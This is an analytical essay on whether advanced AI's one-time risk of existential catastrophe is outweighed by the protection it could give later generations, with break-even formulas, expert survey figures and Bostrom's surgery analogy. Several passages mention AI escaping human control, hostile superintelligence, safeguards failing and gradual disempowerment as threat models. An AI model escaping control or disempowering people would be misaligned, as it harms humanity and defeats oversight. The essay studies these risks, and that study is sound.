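# AI risk now, protection later: how the dangers and benefits of an AI transition fall across generations

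## What is the netting argument, and why does its timing matter?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers who study such catastrophes worry about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence, among other things. An AI system far more capable than people, which the literature calls superintelligence, might escape human control and destroy humanity, but if it did what people wanted, it might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. The netting argument is that AI is worth its risk because it removes more risk from other sources than it adds.

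The risk and the protection may fall at different times. If the arrival of advanced AI ends in disaster, it will probably strike the people alive at the time and their children. The protection builds up a little each year, so most of it may go to people born centuries later. Humanity as a whole could therefore be safer even if those first generations are less safe.

### The argument step by step

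Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Humanity already faces a risk of existential catastrophe from sources other than AI.
2. Advanced AI, if its arrival goes well, would remove much of that risk.
3. The arrival of advanced AI carries a risk of existential catastrophe of its own.
4. The risk removed is larger than the risk added, so the total falls.
5. Building advanced AI is therefore worth its risk.

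Someone can accept the first three steps without accepting the rest. Whether the total falls depends on how large the risks are and how long a period the total covers. Concluding from a lower total that AI is "worth its risk" also requires a moral judgment that dangers to different groups of people should be added together. The argument leaves out everything else that AI might bring, such as wealth or better medicine, so a case for AI built on those benefits could succeed even if this argument failed.

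### Transition risk and state risk

The risk that AI adds and the risk that it removes accumulate in different ways. The chance that the arrival of advanced AI ends in catastrophe is a transition risk, which people run once, while passing from one condition to another. The risk that AI removes is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls transition risk "step risk". The entry gives an asteroid strike as an example of a state risk, because a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 unless somebody can deflect the asteroid. Bostrom compares state risk to the danger a soldier faces while he keeps his head above the parapet, and transition risk to the danger of crossing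 a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

Treating AI as a single step is a simplification. Companies and governments may introduce advanced AI gradually, and its dangers may persist after the first systems have proved safe, for instance if someone later misuses one. Part of the AI risk would then be state risk, and less of the AI risk would fall on the first generation.

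The calculation of state risk starts with the background hazard, λ, the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from sources other than AI. If λ stays constant, the chance that humanity survives for *t* years is (1 − λ)^*t*, which for small values of λ is almost exactly e^(−λ*t*). At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving a decade, about 90% of surviving a century and about 37% of surviving a millennium. These chances fall because the risk accumulates, although anyone alive in a thousand years would still face the same 0.1% risk each year as people alive today.

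If the AI transition carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and success ends the background hazard for good, the chance of catastrophe over the first decade is 10% with AI and 1% without it. Over a millennium, it is still 10% with AI but 63% without it. Whether AI looks reckless or prudent therefore depends on the period considered. Over an unlimited future, any constant hazard, however small, drives the chance of survival towards zero, so any gamble with some chance of ending the hazard gives better odds of survival.

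That last result should carry little weight on its own, because it assumes that the hazard would never fall without AI. People might find other ways to reduce it.

### From *Superintelligence* to the operating table

Bostrom put together most of the argument's parts in *Superintelligence*. He expected a superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts and to reduce the risks that people create, since it would make fewer mistakes and might resolve the failures of coordination behind wars and arms races. He concluded that the order in which technologies arrive matters. Advanced nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could also be catastrophic. If superintelligence comes first, humanity faces only one of these dangers, because superintelligence could protect it from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both in turn, because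 nanotechnology could not offer the same protection. So there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it were the riskiest technology of all.

Bostrom did not conclude that faster is better for humanity as a whole. The case for haste depends on AI being equally risky whenever it arrives, and he thought that time to prepare would make it safer. He also judged current state risk to be fairly low, so a decade's delay would add little risk.

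*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online group reading the book, relays an objection from Kenzi Amodei to that second judgement. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen signs of a civilisation spreading among them. Some step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, then something usually stops civilisations like ours. A runaway AI is unlikely to be the cause, because it would probably spread through space as visibly as its makers would have. The danger would have to come from something else, perhaps before AI. This reasoning would raise the background hazard and so strengthen the netting argument, but it is a weak basis for any particular number. The hard step may be behind us, since nobody knows how difficult it is for life to begin. One participant in the discussion also pointed out that an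 AI could destroy a civilisation without then colonising anything.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote a book about the background danger, *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom and that the resulting risk is unsustainable. He expects that over the next few centuries people will either act to protect themselves or very probably lose their long-term potential permanently. His estimates for several familiar dangers are still small. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book gives them as less than 1 in 2,000 per century for natural risks, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage.

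Added together, those come to roughly 0.35% a century. A hazard of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% a century, some 27 times as much. If the background hazard is that high, most of it must come from other sources, either engineered pandemics or technologies that do not exist yet. These are also the risks with the least evidence. Ord did predict, in an interview with Andy Fitch, that risks from engineered pandemics and from AI would emerge over the coming hundred years, and that new risks would arrive at a growing pace.

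Ord's remedy is a more careful civilisation. He told Fitch that managing existential risk will take significant new institutions, and suggested official representatives for future generations as one possibility. This matters for the netting argument because removing a risk counts as a benefit of AI only if the risk would otherwise have remained. If people could reduce the risk by other means, AI would have less of it to remove.

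Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs the two sides against each other. Critics had compared AI development to Russian roulette; Hunt and Yampolskiy, for example, argued in 2023 that building superintelligence is riskier than that. Bostrom rejects the comparison because forgoing superintelligence, unlike declining to play Russian roulette, would still leave us in danger. He describes the choice as "between different risky trajectories". About 170,000 people die every day, and humanity remains exposed to existential risks that he expects to grow.

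Bostrom proposes a different analogy, a patient with advanced heart disease. Untreated, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small daily risk of a fatal attack that adds up. Bypass surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. The patient can sensibly accept that risk, and by his calculations people alive today could accept very high odds of an AI catastrophe for the years they stand to gain.

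Bostrom is right that comparing AI development to Russian roulette wrongly assumes a safe alternative. We still need to know how dangerous life would be without advanced AI, and whether a safer way to develop it will soon be available. He treats both questions as open to analysis.

### One patient or many people

In the surgery example, the patient who risks dying on the table is also the one who lives longer if the operation succeeds. But humanity is a succession of different people, and those who live through the arrival of AI may be long dead by the time most of the protection comes. Anyone who pictures humanity as a single patient has no reason to ask who takes the risk and who benefits.

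The surgery comparison works best where Bostrom applies it, to living people who will otherwise die of illness or old age. He puts their average remaining life at about 40 years, which he models as a 2.5% chance of death each year. An existential risk of 0.1% a year is a small part of that, and adds up to slightly less than 4% over 40 years. A person with 40 years to live who accepted a 10% transition risk purely for protection against other existential catastrophes would be replacing a risk of about 4% with one of 10%. So surgery is attractive to Bostrom's patient mostly because it might lead to a cure for ageing. The netting argument concerns only existential risk, and most of the benefit of reducing that risk goes to other people.

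A closer medical parallel might be a risky operation on a young woman that would free all her descendants from a hereditary disease. The operation might well be worth doing, but her doctors could not justify it to her as though she stood to gain most. Her descendants also have a stake in the risk, though, because they will never exist if she dies before having children. Similarly, a catastrophe during the AI transition would prevent every later generation from existing, so later people have a stake in the early risk even though none of them would be alive to experience it.

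### Whose safety counts

Moral theories disagree about how much those later people matter. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, which in this debate usually means people already alive. On an impersonal view, the welfare of everyone who will ever live counts, including people whose existence depends on the choice.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that a utilitarian who adds up all welfare should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point, because the future could last for billions of years. A person-affecting utilitarian, however, has to balance safety against speed, since people now alive will die of old age during a long wait. Bostrom also explained why the person-affecting view tends to leave out future people. Any action with large effects on the future changes which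 sperm fertilises which egg, and so changes who is born. Because the alternative would have produced different people, the action typically makes no particular future person better or worse off.

The person-affecting view can also favour caution. *Superintelligence 27* notes that living people have much more to lose in a catastrophe once they have a reasonable chance of very long lives.

In the 2026 surgery comparison, Bostrom explicitly adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for future work. A netting argument that covers a thousand years needs the impersonal view, because most of the people who would be protected have not been born. It would therefore be a mistake to defend the favourable total from the long-run argument with the comparison to a patient choosing surgery for himself.

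### Timing, transfer and justification

Three claims are easily run together here, and each could be true or false for its own reasons.

The claim that AI's risk comes early and its protection late is empirical. It would be wrong if the background hazard were very high. For instance, if an engineered pandemic were likely to end civilisation within ten years, AI would protect the same generation that it endangered. The claim would also be wrong if AI remained dangerous for centuries after its arrival.

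A further claim is that building AI is a risk transfer, meaning a choice that lowers the risk to some people by raising it for others. This does not follow merely from the risk coming early and the protection late. If successful AI let people now alive live for many centuries, as Bostrom thinks it could, the people who bore the early risk would also get much of the later protection. Whether there is a transfer also depends on how one counts people who would never be born if the transition failed.

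The final claim is a moral one, that transferring risk between generations needs more justification than a better overall chance of survival. Someone who cares only about that overall chance can agree that the present generation would bear risk for the safety of later ones and still see nothing more to justify. But those who think it wrong to endanger some people for the benefit of others without their consent will want a further reason, however much the overall chance improves.

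## Which generations would be safer, and which less safe?

Suppose that people build advanced AI now, that its arrival ends in existential catastrophe with probability *x*, and that success removes every other existential hazard for good. Every later generation then lives with probability 1 − *x*, whether it comes fifty years afterwards or five thousand, because the only danger to its existence is already past. Without AI, a generation *t* years ahead lives with probability e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the background hazard, and that chance keeps falling. At some point the two chances are equal:

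1 − *x* = e^(−λ*t*), so *t* = −ln(1 − *x*) / λ

This is the break-even date. If somebody builds AI, people born before this date are less likely to live, and people born after it are more likely to. When *x* is small, −ln(1 − *x*) is only a little larger than *x*, so the date falls roughly when the accumulated background hazard equals the transition risk.

Break-even dates, in years after the transition:

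| Transition risk (*x*) | λ = 1% a year | λ = 0.1% a year | λ = 0.01% a year | λ = 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 101 | 8,700 |
| 5% | 5 | 51 | 513 | 45,000 |
| 10% | 11 | 105 | 1,054 | 92,000 |
| 20% | 22 | 223 | 2,231 | 194,000 |
| 50% | 69 | 693 | 6,931 | 603,000 |

The right-hand column uses an upper limit on the rate of natural extinction, which applies if natural events such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are the only other dangers. With a 10% transition risk and a hazard of 0.1% a year, building AI makes the next three or four generations less likely to live and all later ones more likely. If the hazard is 0.01% a year, building AI makes everyone in the next thousand years less likely to live.

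Someone who is unsure about λ should average the chances of survival, not the break-even dates. If hazards of 0.1% and 0.01% a year seem equally likely, the average chance of survival falls to 90% after 199 years, which is the break-even date for a 10% transition risk. Averaging the separate break-even dates of 105 and 1,054 years would give about 580. Even a moderate probability that the world is very dangerous therefore brings the break-even date much closer.

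### Being born and staying alive

The break-even date is about whether a generation gets to live at all. We can also ask how likely the people who do live are to die in an existential catastrophe. The answers are quite different, as these figures for a 10% transition risk and a background hazard of 0.1% a year show:

| Person | Chance of being born, without AI | Chance of being born, with AI | Risk of dying in a catastrophe, without AI | Risk of dying in a catastrophe, with AI |
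|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive now, 40 years left | already born | already born | 3.9% | 10% |
| Born today, 80 years left | already born | already born | 7.7% | 10% |
| Born in 30 years, lives 80 years | 97% | 90% | 7.7% | 0 |
| Born in 200 years, lives 80 years | 82% | 90% | 7.7% | 0 |

(The chances of being born count only the risk that a catastrophe comes first.)

People alive at the transition are less safe with AI. To break even, they would have to live another 105 years, which is out of reach unless AI also lengthens lives. People born two centuries later do better with AI on both counts.

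The measures give different results for near descendants, such as a child born thirty years after the transition. If the transition fails, this child is never born. If it succeeds, the child grows up without the old hazards. The 10% risk therefore lowers the child's chance of being born but adds no danger to the child's life. AI is bad for everyone born in the next 105 years by the first measure, but good for everyone born after the transition by the second.

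We can combine the two by asking how likely someone is to be born and then live 80 years without a catastrophe. Without AI this chance is e^(−λ(*t* + 80)), and with AI it is 90%. The two chances are equal for a person born about 25 years after the transition, so on this measure the losers are the people alive at the transition and roughly one generation of their children. Which measure to use is partly a moral choice, since it depends on whether we should count never being born as a harm.

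### How large is the transition risk?

Nobody can calculate the transition risk from past cases, so every figure for it is a judgment. The best-known survey asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The paper also reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked nearly the same question, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, but a tenfold gap still suggests that estimates depend heavily on who is asked.

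The wording of the questions may also affect the answers. Critics argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the framing of the question inflates the answers. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite the finding that machine learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly different versions of questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024 but gives no results.

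*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of asking 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. The models learned from human writing, so the 10% figure is hardly an independent estimate.

More recent human forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute polls regularly. In May and June 2026, the institute asked about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

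Killing a tenth of humanity is far less severe than extinction, so these experts presumably put the risk of extinction well below 10%. However, an AI system might take permanent control without killing many people, which would be an existential catastrophe but would not meet the panel's definition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Those outcomes also fall far short of extinction, so the figures cannot simply be used as *x*.

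Some people who work on the technology are more worried. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% (Ali, 2026), but he judged the risk from current systems to be low, as Maxwell (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*.

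Insiders may know things about these systems that outsiders do not, but they are a small group who chose to speak. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), the security experts thought the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic. That reading is reasonable, but it does not tell us what more capable systems might do.

Careful argument has not settled the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12%. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the break-even date is 223 years on the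 experts' estimate and a little over one year on the sceptics'.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, so the results don't show whose longer-term forecasts to trust. If one group had clearly done better, that would have shown only that it was better at predicting the next three years.

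Many of these figures are also too low for the formula, because they include the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI, whereas the formula uses the risk if somebody does. In 2020, for instance, Toby Ord estimated a 10% existential risk from AI over a century by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it came. His *x* was therefore 20%, which doubles the time to break-even compared with using 10%.

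Estimates also differ in which dangers they include. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, including misuse of AI by people, organisations and states. If a terrorist started a pandemic with a pathogen designed using AI, someone might count the deaths as an AI risk in *x* and again as a pandemic risk in λ, and so credit AI with removing a danger it had created.

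The date of the transition determines who the first generation is. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the same panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 if this happens at all, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. On that schedule, many of today's older people would die before the transition, and many of the people exposed to it have not yet been born. If the catastrophe came within the decade Hubinger has in mind, nearly everyone exposed to it would already be alive today.

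### How large is the background hazard?

The firmest figures are for natural hazards, because humanity has a long record of surviving them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million if the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, and about one in ten if it were 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* goes back some two million years, and a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long corresponds to a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year.

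These are upper limits on the risk, so the 92,000 years in the table above is the earliest break-even date consistent with the last limit. If we use the near-certain limit of 1 in 14,000, we can conclude only that the date is at least about 1,500 years away.

Only survivors can do this calculation, so the limits could be wrong if extinction was always likely and our ancestors were lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this possibility and found that in most versions it changed the limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction rates had been very high, the few species that survived to do science would mostly have developed it unusually fast and would have short histories, but ours is long. The argument fails only if science was almost bound to take close to 200,000 years, which they found implausible. The limits are also consistent with the fossil record of other mammals and the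 frequency of mass extinctions.

The method cannot estimate the risk from dangers that earlier humans did not face. For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley collected several estimates. Martin Hellman analysed how a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis could lead to war between the United States and Russia, and put the risk from such crises at 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Luisa Rodriguez combined forecasts from experts and superforecasters and reached 0.38% a year for war between the two countries. In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070 at 11%, or about 0.26% a year.

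Most such wars would probably not be existential catastrophes. Rodriguez estimated that an American–Russian nuclear exchange would cause a famine killing 5.5 billion people on average, though some climate researchers doubt it would be that severe. Even that toll would leave billions alive. *Extinction of the human species* points out that an extinction event would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves.

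Ord put the chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century at 5% and the existential risk from it at 0.1%, so he apparently thought about one such war in fifty would end humanity's prospects. Applying that fraction to Rodriguez's 0.38% annual chance of nuclear war gives an existential risk of roughly 0.008% a year. With a 10% transition risk, the break-even date is then about 1,400 years away. If only one war in a thousand ended humanity's prospects, a fraction Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use for illustration, the date would be nearly 28,000 years away. On these numbers, nuclear war is a weak reason for people alive today to accept a 10% risk from AI.

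Engineered pandemics matter more. Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance that the human population falls by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100, and a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen is the cause if it does. Shulman and Thornley multiplied these to get 7.6%, or about 0.1% a year. Engineered pandemics alone would therefore produce an *existential* hazard of 0.1% a year only if nearly every pandemic of that size caused human extinction.

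At a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median participant estimated a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. If the same ratio held for the pandemics that Metaculus forecasters expect, so that one in five were existential, the hazard would be about 0.02% a year and the break-even date would be about 500 years away. Ord's 2020 estimate of 3% a century gives about 350 years. The agreement between the two is weak evidence, since both rest on judgments about an event with no precedent. But a much lower hazard would also be hard to defend, because laboratories have leaked pathogens, states have run weapons programmes, and the number of people with the necessary skills is growing.

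Ord's 2020 estimates of existential risk over a century were one in six from all sources and one in ten from AI. If the risks are independent, that leaves about 7.4% for everything else, or 0.077% a year. The break-even date is then 137 years for a transition risk of 10%, and 290 years for the 20% that Ord thought likely if AI was built. More than half of the 7.4% comes from dangers other than pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and nature, largely future technologies that nobody can yet describe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly concludes from Ord's numbers that natural hazards, nuclear war and climate change are too small to justify hurrying AI, and that the strongest case for haste rests on technologies such as synthetic biology.

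The 2026 expert panel comes close to providing estimates of both the dangers and the benefits of AI from the same people. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 15% from any cause, of which 10 percentage points are AI-related. If progress is slow, the AI-related risk is 2% and makes up about 30% of the total, which suggests a total of around 7%. Subtracting the AI-related risk leaves about 5% for other causes in both cases.

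These experts seem to think that rapid AI progress would roughly double the danger this century while removing almost none of the danger from other causes. This comparison is rough, because medians do not subtract or divide exactly and the question was about large catastrophes rather than existential ones. Still, if the experts expected AI to start protecting people soon after it arrived, the risk from other causes should look smaller in the rapid case, and it does not. Some of them gave as a reason in their written comments that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it.

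### A time of perils

All the dates so far assume that λ stays constant for centuries. Many people who worry about existential risk think instead that we live in a "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase. On this hypothesis, humanity has gained the technology to destroy itself before learning to manage it, so the risk is high now and will stay high for perhaps a few centuries, but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives.

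When the hazard changes over time, the break-even date comes when the accumulated hazard, ∫λ d*t*, reaches −ln(1 − *x*), which may never happen. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the total accumulated hazard is finite, in which case that chance is e^(−∫λ d*t*). If the total risk humanity would ever face without AI is smaller than *x*, then building AI makes every generation less likely to live, including the most distant. Assuming a constant hazard rules this out.

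The table compares several paths that the background hazard might take, each against a transition risk of 10%:

| Background hazard without AI | Break-even date | Risk to a person with 40 years left, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year, permanently | 1,054 years | 0.4% |
| 0.1% a year, permanently | 105 years | 3.9% |
| 0.1% a year for a century, then 1 in 870,000 | about 4,800 years | 3.9% |
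| 0.05% a year for a century, then none | never | 2.0% |
| 2% a year for ten years, then 0.01% | about 5 years | 18% |

Low, lasting hazards take centuries to add up to 10%, so most of AI's protection against them comes later. In the bottom row, the danger is high and near, and a person alive now would be safer with AI than without it, so there would be little or no conflict between generations.

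The bottom row would be a strong case for AI if we had good reason to believe it, but its 2% yearly hazard is about 65 times the rate implied by Ord's estimate of 3% a century for engineered pandemics. AI would also have to arrive, and people would have to use it for defence, before the danger struck.

The second and third rows are identical for the first hundred years. But if the perils end in year 100, just before the break-even point, that point moves from 105 years to about 4,800. Whether people born in 2200 would be better off with AI can therefore depend on whether humanity would by then have made itself safe in some other way.

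The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it would. In *High risk, low reward*, he assumes that every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, and calculates the value of reducing the risk in this century alone. On these assumptions, removing all of it is worth at most one extra century of human life. High risk leaves less to save because it shortens the expected future. If the risk is 20% a century, people who survive this one face another 20% in the next, and so on, so the expected future is only about four centuries long.

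The time of perils would change this result. Suppose that the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the perils last for fifty centuries, the same reduction is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly not reach the safe period.

Thorstad then argues there is little reason to expect a short time of perils. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they do not explain how this would reduce the risk many times over. Several nations already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so even if one of them came to care about all of humanity, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but an engineered disease could travel by spaceship, and a hostile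 superintelligence would probably reach the settlements too. Thorstad thinks the best argument is the economic one, that richer societies buy more safety, but he also questions its assumptions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their revised model meets his criticism.

If only AI would end the perils, the background hazard would persist without it, so AI could prevent more harm. At a background risk of 20% a century, a 10% transition risk would break even after only 47 years. If the perils would end without AI, less of the resulting safety would be due to AI. A supporter of the netting argument can therefore accept much of Thorstad's scepticism about wisdom and space travel, but cannot use hopes about wisdom and space travel to predict a safe future and then credit that safety to AI.

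The argument then depends on whether AI could end the perils, a possibility Thorstad sets aside in a footnote as too large a subject for one paper. Several readers of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed it after Harris (2023) published *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's argument. The user Larks objected that the paper had left out the main argument, since AI was the main reason most people believed in the time of perils. Another user, titotal, thought it wishful to expect AI to cut all existential risk to almost nothing forever. titotal calculated that if AI permanently halved a risk of 20% per century, the expected future would grow only from four centuries to nine. Wei Dai replied that a civilisation that had already developed every feasible technology could build defences against all the known dangers, with no new inventions left to surprise it.

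Wei Dai's argument seems right, but it assumes that every danger has a defence people will pay for. It also concerns a civilisation that has finished inventing things. In the decades just after the transition, AI might instead speed up discoveries of all kinds, including new weapons. Even if Wei Dai is right about the long run, the first few generations could still miss out on the protection.

### Does the danger end with the transition?

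Suppose now that a successful transition leaves some yearly hazard, λ₁. A generation *t* years ahead then lives with probability (1 − *x*)e^(−λ₁*t*) if people build AI, and the break-even date becomes:

*t* = −ln(1 − *x*) / (λ − λ₁)

With a 10% transition risk and a background hazard (λ) of 0.1% a year, the break-even date is 105 years away if AI ends the hazard and 211 years away if AI only halves it. If the hazard is halved, a later person who lives for 80 years faces a 3.9% risk of dying in a catastrophe, compared with none if it is ended. If the hazard that remains after the transition (λ₁) is as large as λ, there is no break-even date, and every generation is less likely to live with AI than without it.

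AI itself could be a source of λ₁. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes "gradual disempowerment", an idea put forward by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others. In this scenario, many parts of society slowly move out of human control without any one system seizing power, and the danger comes from how these changes interact. For example, an economy run largely by AI might stop responding to what people need, while governments that no longer depended on human workers paid less attention to voters. There might be no clear point at which anyone could say the transition had succeeded.

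Gerald Monroe, another reader in the forum discussion, expected a danger that returns in every century. Monroe argued that as long as AI is much more capable than people, there is some chance that every safeguard against it escaping human control will fail, however many engineers add. A superintelligence that shared human aims would plausibly guard against this better than people could, but this assumes that its aims would stay the same through centuries of copying and redesign.

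The 2026 panel's forecasts are some evidence that the risk would not all come at once. If AI matches the best humans by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. About half the century's risk would come after 2050, more than twenty years after such systems appeared. If the danger came from a single step, the forecasts would jump near 2030 and rise little afterwards.

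Spreading the risk out changes who bears it. If AI's 10% risk accumulates evenly over a century, and AI removes the background hazard of 0.1% a year from the start, a person with 40 years left faces a risk of 4.1% with AI and 3.9% without it. If the whole AI risk came at the start, that person would face 10% with AI. Spreading it out nearly removes the added burden on people alive now, but their children and grandchildren lose the safe world that a quick success would have given them. Someone born twenty years after the transition who lived for 80 years would face a risk of about 8%, roughly the same as without AI. The break-even date would still be 105 years away.

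## What do people alive today stand to gain?

If people alive today gained enough from AI, it would be unfair to say that they were bearing its risk for the sake of their descendants. Protection against other existential catastrophes would probably not be a large enough gain, but longer and better lives might be.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He considers this cautious, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that still kill healthy young people. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise succeeds, it raises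 life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even risk is therefore about 97%.

His general formula uses the yearly death rate before and after a successful launch, *m*₀ and *m*₁, and the quality of a year of life before and after, *q*₀ and *q*₁. Launching is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If AI adds only 20 years, so that life expectancy rises from 40 to 60, the break-even risk drops to 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life is now, the risk rises to 67%.

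If AI ended a background hazard of 0.1% a year but did nothing for medicine, life expectancy would rise by 20 months and the break-even risk would be 4%. Curing ageing and disease therefore accounts for nearly all of the 97% break-even risk.

Very long lives would make existential safety much more valuable to the living, though. If a hazard of 0.1% a year remained, a person who could otherwise expect to live 1,400 years would expect to live about 580. About 93% of the people who came through a successful transition would still be alive at the break-even date of 105 years, so they would receive much of the later protection themselves.

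### If later years count for less

The 97% figure treats a year of life as equally valuable whenever it comes and however many other years a person has. Bostrom doubts that most people see their lives this way. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. He therefore also tries a version in which extra years have diminishing value, using estimates from health economics. The value of a life grows with its length to the power 0.74, so doubling a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. In another version, people have a pure time preference (δ) of 3% a year within their own lives, so a year of life fifty years away counts less than a quarter as much as a year now.

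His formulas give these break-even risks if the quality of life stays the same:

| How people value extra years | AI adds 1,360 years | AI adds 20 years | AI only ends a hazard of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 33% | 4% |
| Diminishing value | 93% | 26% | 3% |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 44% | 15% | 2% |
| Both | 35% | 11% | 1% |

Discounting makes the bigger difference, because most of a 1,400-year life lies far in the future. A 10% transition risk is still worth taking throughout the first column, only just worth taking at the bottom of the second, and not worth taking anywhere in the third. How people value their own distant future therefore matters less than whether AI would greatly extend their lives.

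### How long the living would wait

People could also launch later, when AI is safer. Let α be the rate of safety progress, the proportion by which a year of waiting lowers the transition risk. Waiting also has a cost, since some people die each year before they can benefit. In Bostrom's basic timing model, life expectancy is highest if people launch as soon as the transition risk has fallen to

*x** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* = −ln(1 − α)

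If α is 5%, this threshold is 32%. People who face a 20% risk should launch at once, and people who face a 50% risk should wait about nine years. Here are the best waits in years for other values:

| Transition risk if launched now | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 20% | α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
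| 90% | 26 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 4.7 |

Waiting achieves little if safety improves slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast. These dates suit only the people alive today. The best date for humanity's survival would usually be much later, because ordinary deaths during the wait would not count against waiting.

Discounting can lengthen or shorten the best wait, depending on how much better life becomes. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, discounting at 3% lengthens the best wait from about nine years to 15 if life after the launch is longer but no better than now. This is because the distant centuries lose most of their value while the danger at launch keeps its full weight. If life after the launch is twice as good, discounting shortens the wait from 8.5 years to 5.7, because impatient people dislike postponing the improvement. At this rate of safety progress,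 the effect changes direction when life after AI is about one and a half times as good as life now.

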